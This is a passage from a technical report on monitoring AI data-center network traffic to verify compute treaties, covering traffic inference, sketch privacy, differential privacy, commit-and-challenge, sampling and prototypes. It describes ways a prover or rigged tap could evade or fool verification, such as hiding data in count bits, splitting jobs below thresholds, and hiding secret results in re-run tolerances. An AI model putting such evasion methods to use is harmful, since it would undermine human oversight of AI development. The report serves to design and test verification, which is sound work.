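| Traffic matrix, one-minute windows | Yes | No | Only if the step time is known | Yes, to the minute |
| Count-Min sketch, one-minute windows | Yes, to anyone who can guess it | No | Only if the step time is known | Yes, to the minute |
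| HyperLogLog sketches of each accelerator's partners | Most of it, to anyone with the hash function | No | No | Only complete stops |
| Bytes per link, every 15 seconds | Very little | No | No | Yes, to within 15 seconds |

### What researchers have inferred from traffic

Several groups have tested how much an outsider can infer about a model from encrypted traffic, mostly on systems much smaller than AI clusters. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studied federated learning, in which separate devices train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. Its classifier used only the size, direction and timing of Wi-Fi packets, recorded in windows of about five minutes. It separated convolutional networks, which mainly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms,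 was over 98%, but at most 91% when other kinds of models were also present. An update takes about four bytes per weight, so its length also reveals the number of weights. *FLINT* (2026) infers a model's design from 5G radio signals, without access to individual packets.

These experiments distinguished broad families of small models on a few devices. Traffic in an AI cluster is more regular and probably reveals more. A rival could run the calculation that Li and colleagues used to predict traffic for many possible designs and layouts, then keep the ones that match the observed traffic.

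Mixture-of-experts models are harder to infer from their traffic because it depends partly on the text being processed. However, these models are trained to spread tokens evenly across the experts, and Li and colleagues report that the traffic becomes more even as training progresses. A series of traffic matrices might therefore show roughly how far along a training run is.

### Removing detail

The simplest protection is to drop the packets' payloads, but this also removes the evidence of what the accelerators computed. On links to the outside world, the remaining metadata can still reveal a lot. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers 60,000 exchanges between users and ten language models. A classifier using only the metadata of encrypted packets identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of prompt was used with 76.7%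 accuracy. A monitor on these links should therefore not give the verifier timestamped headers for every packet.

The taps can replace each address with a random pseudonym, but this hides only which physical machines took part. In the eight-accelerator example, suppose accelerators 1 to 8 become K, D, T, B, R, M, H and W. The matrix then shows that K sends 192 MB to D, D to T, T to B, and B back to K. R, M, H and W form a second ring. K and R exchange 50 MB in each direction, as do D and M, T and H, and B and W. Anyone who knows how training works can still see four copies of a model, each split into two halves. They can also calculate from the 192 MB that the model has 128 million weights, assuming two-byte gradients.

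If labels replace the addresses, the verifier can no longer compare the traffic with a plan of the building. LLMPrism relies on such a plan, so the labels would at least have to show which accelerators share a server. The labels also need to be made with a secret key, because with only 16,384 addresses, anyone could undo a plain hash by hashing every address and comparing the results. Changing the labels after each window would make it harder to follow a particular machine, but the verifier could no longer add matrices from different windows.

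**Merging accelerators into racks.** A matrix of traffic between the reference cluster's 1,024 racks doesn't show which of a rack's 16 accelerators exchanged data. How much this hides depends on where the developer placed the job. If accelerators 1 to 4 of the small example were in one rack and 5 to 8 in another, the matrix would show only the 200 MB of pipeline transfers in each direction, and not the gradient rings. If each rack instead held both halves of one copy of the model, the pipeline transfers would be hidden and the matrix would show a ring of four racks, each sending 384 MB to the next.

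The verifier can then no longer count the accelerators in a job. A job that uses one accelerator in each of 1,000 racks looks as widespread as one that uses all 16,000 accelerators in those racks. Two unrelated jobs that share a rack also look like one job.

Traffic totals over longer windows reveal less about a training run. The Llama 3 run completes about 580 steps in an hour, and an hourly total doesn't show whether an accelerator sent 24 GB in each of those steps or 12 GB in each of 1,160. Hourly totals also help to hide the model's size. With the same layout and the same number of tokens per step, a model with half as many weights sends half as many gradients per step, but each step takes only about half as long, so both models send roughly the same volume of gradients per hour.

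With hourly windows, the verifier can no longer see the timing of individual training steps. Short faults are also harder to see, since a ten-minute stop lowers the hourly total by only 17%.

**Thresholds.** The monitor could identify on site which accelerators are working together and report only groups of more than, say, 1,000, with each group's size and running time. This would hide all smaller jobs and the layout of the large ones. But the verifier would not notice if the prover split a project into several jobs of 900 accelerators. The verifier would also have to rely on the monitor's classification of whether a reported group was training a model or serving one.

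### Why losing information does not make a sketch private

*Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin, 2018) shows that sketches from HyperLogLog and similar methods of counting distinct items are not safe to hand over, even though they cannot reproduce the original traffic. To count a shared address only once when merged, these sketches have to contain traces of the addresses already in them.

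An attacker who knows the hash function can copy a sketch, add an address to the copy and check whether it changes. If it does, the address was not in the original sketch; otherwise, it probably was. Desfontaines and colleagues calculated the effect for a sketch of 1,000 people. For the 500 most exposed, an attacker who initially sees a 10% chance that a certain person is in the sketch can become more than 83% sure, and one who starts at 50% can become 98% sure.

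Suppose a HyperLogLog sketch with 1,024 registers records the ten partners to which one accelerator on the reference cluster sends data. An attacker could test every address against the sketch and narrow the 16,383 possible partners down to about 120, including the ten real ones. With a second sketch of the senders to each accelerator, the attacker could test every pair twice, leaving fewer than one false partner per accelerator on average. Sketches meant to show only how many partners each accelerator has would then reveal almost the whole layout.

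Desfontaines and colleagues proved that adding noise cannot solve this problem while the sketches remain accurate and mergeable, and they recommend protecting such sketches as carefully as the raw data. A secret value in the hash function prevents the simple attack, but sketches can be merged only if they share the secret, and an attacker can recover part of an address's hash by comparing several sketches known to contain that address. It is safer to keep the sketches on site and release only the estimated counts.

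Their proof does not cover sketches that count bytes, but those sketches are not private by default either. A rival who suspects a particular layout can look up every pair in it. In the reference cluster's 11 MB Count-Min sketch, a pair without traffic has only a 1.9% chance of appearing busy, so a few wrong pairs are enough to rule out a wrong guess. *Differentially Private Linear Sketches* (Zhao, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier attempt to prove that Count Sketch is private without added noise. The researchers who attempted it later acknowledged problems in the proof.

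### Hiding small jobs with noise

Even a single exact total can reveal a small job. If the cluster's traffic rises from 3,072 TB in one minute to 3,264 TB in the next, a job on 64 accelerators may have started at full speed. Differential privacy, the usual protection against such comparisons, adds random noise to the result before release. The noise has to be large enough that one protected item makes little difference to what the verifier sees. For any set Z of possible results,

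Pr[result in Z with the item] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in Z without the item] + δ,

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the first part of the bound fails, and some methods don't need it.

The parties have to decide what counts as an item. Most of the research on sketches protects a single packet or update, but a developer would want to hide an entire job. Suppose the monitor releases one total for one minute and the parties want to hide any job on up to 64 accelerators. At full speed, such a job sends

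64 × 50 GB/s × 60 s = 192 TB.

The monitor can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. A scale b sets the distribution's width, and the chance that the noise exceeds x in a given direction is ½ × e^(−x/b). With ε = 1, b has to equal the most that one item can contribute, 192 TB. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a certain small job was running could then raise that estimate to at most 23% after seeing the summary.

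A run on 1,024 accelerators at full speed sends 3,072 TB, or 16 times the noise scale. If the verifier sets its threshold halfway, at 1,536 TB, it has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of missing the run and the same chance of a false alarm on an idle cluster.

In practice, the large run would probably use only about 10% of its network capacity. It would then send 307 TB, only 1.6 times the noise scale, so the verifier could easily miss it. The parties can fix this by capping the traffic the monitor counts at 0.3 TB per accelerator per minute. A 64-accelerator job can then add at most 19.2 TB. The noise scale shrinks in proportion, and the large run's traffic is again 16 times the noise scale.

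The total also doesn't show whether the cluster ran one job on 1,024 accelerators or sixteen jobs on 64 each. The noise hides any one of the sixteen jobs, but not all of them together. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would have to group the accelerators into jobs before adding noise.

The large run itself gets practically no protection. It counts as sixteen protected items, so e^ε becomes e^16, or almost nine million. This is unavoidable because the verifier is supposed to see the run. However, the verifier also learns the run's traffic volume, with a typical error of only 6%.

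The run's layout stays hidden only because a single total does not contain it. Suppose the monitor instead added up the traffic matrix over 54 days, the shorter of the two estimates for the Llama 3 run, and then added noise with a scale of 19.2 TB to every cell. A pair that sent 30 GB a minute would total 2.3 PB, more than 120 times the noise scale. The verifier could recover the entire layout, while the noise would fully protect only small jobs lasting no more than a minute.

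### Noise on sketches and lists

Zhao and colleagues add noise to Count-Min and Count Sketch by starting the counters at random values from a normal distribution instead of zero. The monitor then updates and reads the sketch as usual. For Count-Min, they also add a constant to every counter so that the estimates still almost never fall below the true totals. The verifier can query the finished sketch any number of times without learning more than the guarantee allows, because the noise is already in the counters.

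The amount of noise again depends on what it has to hide. For a sketch with five rows, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, a few tens of kilobytes of noise per counter hide one packet. This barely affects the measurement of a pair's 30 GB a minute, but a developer is unlikely to care about hiding one packet. Hiding a 64-accelerator job takes at least 29 TB of noise per counter, even with the cap and no two of the job's pairs sharing a counter. That is almost 1,000 times a typical pair's traffic, so the verifier could no longer see which accelerators work together.

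Lists such as those Misra-Gries produces need a different method, because removing one packet can change every count on the list. An earlier private version of Misra-Gries therefore needed noise proportional to the length of the list, or about 8,000 packets for 8,000 flows with ε = 1.

*Better Differentially Private Approximate Histograms and Heavy Hitters using the Misra-Gries Sketch* (Lebeda and Tětek, 2023) shows that if the two lists contain the same flows, either one count differs by one or all of them do. Its method hides the first case by adding separate noise to each count, and the second by also adding the same random number to every count. Both kinds of noise have a scale of 1/ε, regardless of how long the list is. The paper also shows that another published method gave less privacy than promised because it added too little noise.

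The names on the list can give away information as well, since a single packet can decide whether a flow appears at all. Lebeda and Tětek therefore remove every flow whose noisy count is below

1 + 2 × ln(3/δ)/ε,

which is about 31 packets with the values above. Holland (2025), in *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private*, extended the approach to Space-Saving, which was more accurate than private Misra-Gries in his tests. A threshold of 31 packets would have no visible effect on an AI cluster, where a pair of accelerators sends millions of packets a minute. But like the packet-level noise for sketches, these methods would have to add vastly more noise to hide a whole job.

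### Releasing results again and again

Each release that includes a job uses up part of that job's privacy budget, because the values of ε add up. A monitor that reports every minute for 54 days makes 77,760 releases. If each has ε = 1, the privacy guarantee is worthless for a small job that runs the whole time, since the verifier can average out the noise.

The monitor could add more noise to each release. Laplace noise would need a scale of 1.5 EB per minute to keep the combined ε at 1, which is thousands of times what the 1,024-accelerator run sends. Normally distributed noise works better because it only has to grow with the square root of the number of releases. With δ at one in a million, its standard deviation would be about 29 PB. Single reports would be too noisy to use, but averages would still be useful. The average traffic from a run on all 16,384 accelerators at 10% load would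 be four standard deviations above zero after about nine hours. For a run on 1,024 accelerators, it would be only three standard deviations above zero after the full 54 days.

Reporting less often is simpler. Weekly totals would mean eight releases, each using an eighth of the budget. The full-cluster run's weekly traffic would then be 32 times the noise scale, and the 1,024-accelerator run's only twice. A single total at the end would bring the smaller run back to 16 times the noise scale, but only after training had finished. An agreement would also last for years, so the parties would have to decide when the budget resets and accept weaker protection for jobs that run past a reset.

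Researchers have developed better methods for running totals, but their privacy guarantees usually cover only a single update. *Scalable Differentially Private Sketches under Continual Observation* (Holland, 2025) uses the binary mechanism, a standard technique that adds noise to the totals for blocks of time whose lengths are powers of two. The total after seven minutes, for example, combines the noisy totals for minutes 1 to 4, minutes 5 to 6, and minute 7. Over 54 days, any running total would need at most 17 blocks, whereas adding up separately released minutes could combine 77,760 noisy values.

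Applying this to a sketch used to mean refreshing the noise in every counter at every step. Holland's method refreshes only a few counters at a time and processed data up to 250 times faster than earlier work. *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications* (Pagh and Sejer, 2026) goes further by generating noise only for the counters that someone reads, in constant time for each value. For a treaty monitor that reports once a week, though, protecting a job that runs for months is a harder problem than speed, and faster noise generation does not help with it.

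### Reporting only yes or no

The strongest restriction is for the monitor to analyze the traffic on site and report only a yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether more than 1,000 accelerators are doing undeclared training. Each answer reveals very little, but if the verifier could change the question every time, ten answers would be enough to identify one of 1,024 possible model sizes. The parties should therefore fix the question in advance.

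This option also removes nearly all the evidence that a verifier could use to investigate. The verifier could not tell whether a "yes" meant the monitor had mistaken a large chatbot service for training, or whether a "no" meant the prover had stayed just below the threshold. A faulty monitor may also fail to raise any alarm. In tests reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a power monitor with an incomplete reference recording missed all 188 hidden training episodes.

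Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a warhead. Its radiation can show that it contains plutonium, for example, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. Researchers have therefore developed information barriers, which are sealed systems that take the measurement, compare it with agreed criteria and show only a green or red light. The host country has to be sure that the system does not leak the measurement, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green. After decades of work, researchers still have no accepted way to prove that complex electronics contain no hidden functions. The task is probably harder for a network monitor, because a developer can change the traffic of a training run, while a warhead's plutonium stays the same between inspections. The monitor would also need much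 more complicated software to recognize a training run.

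## How can both sides trust a summary after the raw traffic is gone?

The prover and the verifier have opposite reasons to distrust any device that summarizes traffic, just as a host and an inspector do with an information barrier. Suppose a tap reports that one accelerator sent another 30 GB in a minute, then deletes the packets, so nobody can repeat the count. The verifier has to worry that the tap received false traffic or missed some real traffic, while the prover has to worry that secrets are hidden in the tap's report.

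A rigged tap could hide a lot of data in the summaries it produces. Changing the last ten bits of a byte count in a one-minute traffic matrix alters the count by at most 1 KB out of 30 GB, which nobody would notice. The reference cluster has 163,840 active pairs, so the tap could hide 205 KB a minute this way. Over a 67-day run, that adds up to almost 20 GB, a tenth of the size of a model with 100 billion weights.

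### Commit and challenge

If the prover can keep the original data, commitments solve much of the problem. A commitment is a cryptographic hash that fixes data without revealing it. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work in a data center:

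1. The tap hashes groups of packets as they pass and sends out only the hashes. Both parties receive them and note the time. (The tap doesn't send timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry hidden data.)
2. The prover keeps the original data, along with a list of which hashes belong to which file or request.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
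4. The prover feeds the data into a closed facility inside its own data center. The facility has at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. Each system checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the declared computation and tests the result against the agreed rules.
6. If the systems agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both parties.

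A prover who cannot produce the data, or whose data does not match the hash, fails the challenge. If the re-run gives a different result, either the declaration was false or something broke, and the parties have to investigate. The facility releases nothing if its systems' outputs differ. The verifier could program its system to cause a mismatch on purpose and so signal one bit of information, so the parties must also limit how many mismatches they will accept.

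Hashed messages, like hashed addresses, are easy to undo if there are few possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a message containing a single token would have only about 200,000 possible values. They calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess most sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together. A byte count would be even easier to guess because it follows from the model's design. A device that commits to a count should therefore hash it together with a long random number.

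### Watching the tap's output

The verifier needs to know that the hashes are correct, and the prover needs to know that nothing else leaves the building. Baker and colleagues outline an approach in which both sides vet the taps that intercept data exchanged between chips. A small computing cluster that both sides can physically secure then checks this data against the declared work. Baker and colleagues list the taps, the trusted cluster and the method of analysis as open research problems.

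The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues design for traffic with the outside world does not need a processor that both sides trust. It first overwrites header fields that could carry hidden messages and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries none. A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the payloads and sends the hashes out over a single optical fiber.

A passive splitter on that fiber gives the prover a copy of the signal. A simple splitter is made of fused glass fibers that divide the light between them, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data, so it would notice any extra bit. Light can also carry information in its timing or wavelength, so the hashes then pass through a prover-controlled device that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at regular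 times.

The prover's device could now change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent. Each side can monitor the other's device but cannot interfere with it.

The same arrangement would work for traffic summaries if a fixed rule determined every bit of the summary from the traffic. The prover could then recompute the byte counts exactly, so a rigged tap could not hide data in them.

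A fixed rule is harder to impose on the models' answers, which also leave through the gateway. A re-run has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could hide the results of secret work in these differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could send out about 40 Mb/s this way.

### Which traffic the prover can keep

Commit and challenge suits traffic with the outside world because the prover can afford to store it. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this traffic would take up 1,260 PB a year without compression. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Commit and challenge also suits storage traffic, because most of that traffic consists of files the prover keeps anyway.

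Traffic between accelerators is too large to keep, so the prover would have to regenerate it when challenged. The regenerated traffic would match the original hash only if it were an exact copy. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. An all-reduce contains billions of such sums, and a single different digit changes the hash.

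Cankaya argues that a prover can nevertheless exactly reproduce the results of serving a model. The prover has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion weights.

Training takes more work to repeat. In a ring all-reduce, the numbers an accelerator passes on may already include gradients from many others. To regenerate one transfer from the Llama 3 run, the prover might have to repeat the work of all 128 copies of the model. On 128 GPUs, enough for one copy, this would take 128 × 6.2 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which is acceptable for an occasional check but too slow for continuous monitoring.

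### Recording a random sample

For this traffic, the monitor can instead record random raw samples alongside the summary. The checkers can then accept a close match with a re-run rather than require an identical hash.

Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each of the 256 fibers that connect a unit of 256 accelerators to other units. The splitters send copies of the traffic to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. The monitor can therefore inspect any link, and the prover cannot predict which one it will record next.

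The recorder handles about 20 Gb/s, or 0.01% of the 204.8 Tb/s that the unit's links can carry. One link carries up to 800 Gb/s counting both directions, so the recorder could run only about a fortieth of the time on a link at full speed. If the unit's links were at 10% load, the recorder would capture 0.1% of the actual traffic.

Cankaya estimates that the equipment costs about $25,000 per unit, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the optical switch. This adds about 0.2% to the roughly $12 million cost of the unit itself. Covering the reference cluster's 32,768 links above the rack switches would take 128 sets of equipment, for $3.2 million.

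The recordings take up more space than the summaries. Capturing 0.01% of the reference cluster's traffic at 10% load produces 0.7 PB a day, which would fill the 2.4 PB set aside for the run in under three and a half days. The parties would have to delete recordings soon after checking them, or sample about a twentieth as much.

The design also has practical limits. The splitters take 5% to 10% of the light from working links, and Cankaya expects a loss of even half a decibel to cause measurably more link failures across a large site. He estimates that covering all the world's AI chips would take about 390,000 optical switches, while manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023.

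### The chance of catching undeclared activity

Suppose a fraction p of all possible recordings would contain undeclared traffic. A single random recording misses it with probability 1 − p. If the recordings are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so about 3/p recordings give a 95% chance of detection whether the cluster has a thousand accelerators or a million. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to challenges of stored hashes. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

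Suppose a hidden job runs on 1,024 of the reference cluster's 16,384 accelerators. Its traffic crosses 6.25% of the links and is present on them 10% of the time. A brief recording of a random link at a random moment contains some of this traffic with probability p = 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.00625. A hundred recordings would have a 47% chance of catching the job, and 500 would have a 96% chance. At one recording a minute, 500 recordings take a little over eight hours.

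The result depends on the recordings being independent. If the verifier made all 500 within one second, they might all fall into a pause when the hidden job was computing but not sending data. Spreading them randomly over several hours avoids this. The formula also assumes that the checkers recognize undeclared traffic whenever a recording contains it. If they recognized it only half the time, the verifier would need twice as many recordings.

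False alarms accumulate in the same way. If technical faults cause one in a thousand honest checks to fail, 500 honest checks have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a cheater could pass off violations as faults if the verifier ignored them. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are typical, and agreeing on steps for further investigation.

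Sampling works best against a prover that will cheat only if it can avoid getting caught, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such a prover has to escape detection in every check, because failing even one would expose the cheating.

### Checking a sketch

The two sides can also use the recordings to check whether the tap computes its summaries correctly. They run the same sketch on the same short window of traffic and compare the resulting tables.

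The tap must commit to its table for a window before it can detect whether the recorder kept that window's traffic. Otherwise, a rigged tap could count correctly only for windows that can be checked. Once the tap has committed, the closed facility opens the recording, and each side's computer builds the table from the recorded packets and compares the result with the tap's.

At 10% load, with traffic spread evenly, one link above a rack switch carries 2.5 GB in a second, which is also the average speed of Cankaya's recorder, although bursts would need a buffer. If recordings of 3,000 randomly chosen one-second windows all match the tap's counts, the verifier can be 95% confident that the tap miscounted in no more than 0.1% of windows. Those recordings would take up 7.5 TB. The monitor adds up sixty one-second tables to make each one-minute table, and it would have to keep the one-second tables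 until the parties had decided whether to check that minute.

The two sides' Count-Min or Count Sketch tables should match in every cell, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. If one side misses a packet, exactly one counter in each row is off by that packet's length. Misra-Gries and Space-Saving results depend on packet order, so both sides also have to process the packets in the recorded order and break ties the same way.

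Small timing differences can cause harmless mismatches. If two clocks differ by a microsecond on when a window ends, a link at full speed carries 50 KB, or about 12 packets, during that microsecond. The parties should therefore end each window at a particular packet instead of a particular time.

A perfect match shows only that the tap correctly counted the traffic it received. Traffic that went around the splitter is missing from both the tap's table and the recording. To find it, the verifier has to look for gaps in packet numbers, compare the totals with port counters it can trust, and inspect the cables.

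### Secret seeds for the hash functions

A sketch's hash functions and the seed, the random number that generates them, must stay secret until the window closes. The prover then needs the seed to check the table. It also needs to know that the verifier did not choose the seed after seeing the traffic.

That would make it easy to frame a prover. In the 11 MB Count-Min sketch described earlier, a pair of accelerators with no traffic has a 1.9% chance of appearing busy. A verifier who could try different seeds on recorded traffic would need about 53 attempts, on average, to find one that made a particular idle pair look busy.

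The verifier can rule out this suspicion by committing to the seed. Before the window opens, it sends the prover a hash of the seed combined with a long random number. After the window closes and the tap has committed to its table, the verifier reveals both numbers. The prover checks them against the hash and recomputes the table from its own copy of the traffic or from a recording.

Commitment alone may not be enough, because training traffic hardly changes from one minute to the next. A verifier could use the traffic from one window to find a seed that makes the summary misleading, then use that seed in the next window. Cankaya and colleagues solve a similar problem in their gateway, where neither side should be able to control the random values that replace header fields. Each side commits to a number and then reveals it, and the gateway combines the two.

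For sketches, the parties could delay part of this exchange. The verifier commits to its number, the prover replies with its own, and the tap combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the verifier's number is 1011 and the prover's is 0110, the seed is 1101. The verifier cannot choose this seed, and the prover cannot work it out until the verifier reveals its number. If the verifier refuses, the parties discard the window and count it as a failure by the verifier.

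The same method can supply the random numbers for sampling packets and for choosing which link to record. An exact table with a counter for every pair needs no seed, which is another reason to prefer it where it fits.

Noise added for privacy requires the opposite arrangement, because a verifier that learned the seed could calculate the noise and subtract it. The prover should therefore hold the secret number, while the verifier's contribution prevents the prover from choosing noise that suits it. The closed facility can then check that the prover added the right amount.

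### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a closed facility. It lets a prover show that a result was computed from private data in a known way, without revealing the data. Here, the prover would show that a published table was computed from packets that match the tap's hashes. The verifier would still need the tap, because a proof cannot establish that those packets were the ones on the wire.

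Such proofs are slow, and measurements for AI models, which Cankaya reviews, give a rough idea of how slow. The ZKML system took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a small model, which involves 189 million arithmetic operations. That is 52,500 operations per second. Updating a five-row Count-Min sketch takes roughly 25 operations per packet, so a machine working at the same speed could prove the updates for about 2,100 packets per second. The reference cluster sends 196 billion packets per second at full speed and about 20 billion at 10% load. Keeping up with the lower rate would take more than nine million such machines, not counting the work of proving that the packets match their hashes.

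Specialized systems are much faster. One of them, zkLLM, proved a run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one GPU, which works out to over a million times as many operations per second. But zkLLM is built for language models, and a sketch's scattered updates would probably speed up much less.

Proofs look more practical for random samples. A one-second recording of one link at 10% load contains about 600,000 packets. At ZKML's speed, proving the sketch updates for each recording would take just under five minutes, so one machine could cover 3,000 recordings in ten days. Proving the hashes would add to that time, perhaps considerably.

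### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports how fast ordinary equipment can hash the traffic behind a tap. The firm sent up to 400 Gb/s to a server with 32 processor cores. Two methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, kept up with all the traffic that arrived in 4,096-byte packets. No method kept up with 64-byte packets, which can arrive at 595 million per second. A BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, reached only about 162 Gb/s with AES-GMAC because each packet had to cross its memory twice.

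Both fast methods use a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, because only the verifier's hardware could produce a valid result. But the prover also has to check the tap's output, and cannot do so without the key. Revealing the key later would let the prover recompute the results, but the results would then no longer work as commitments, because neither method is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding different data with the same result.

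A hash without a key avoids this conflict. Amodo Design tested one such hash, BLAKE3, on live traffic, and it kept up at 400 Gb/s only with packets of 9,000 bytes. An FPGA could be faster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published results that twelve copies of a SHA-3 hashing circuit could process 410 Gb/s using about 13% of a mid-range chip that costs around $4,000.

Hashes also have to be long enough. At the reference cluster's full packet rate, Amodo Design's formula predicts that two different packets would share a 64-bit hash after an average of 0.03 seconds, and a 128-bit hash after almost four years. These figures cover only accidental matches. A prover searching for a match on purpose would find one sooner, so commitments usually use 256 bits.

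Ordinary servers would also be impractical at this scale, because using one for each of the 32,768 links in the reference cluster would require 16 monitoring servers for every GPU server. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports a similar tradeoff from a workshop: programmable network cards are easier to use in experiments, while FPGAs offer better security.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running AI computations on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The firm was still building the pilot in summer 2026. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a packet-hashing tap, Amodo Design listed 17 areas of engineering work this approach needs and rated only four as active. Another young company, Ulyssean, builds software and hardware for AI data centers,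 according to the investor Entrepreneurs First, but does not appear to have publicly shown a tap.

Adversarial testing of these systems is also starting. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site where an independent team attacks verification equipment on working servers. The team writes its own test plan, which the company does not review in advance, and the results become public even if the equipment fails. The first installation has 16 GPUs, about a thousandth of the number in the reference cluster.
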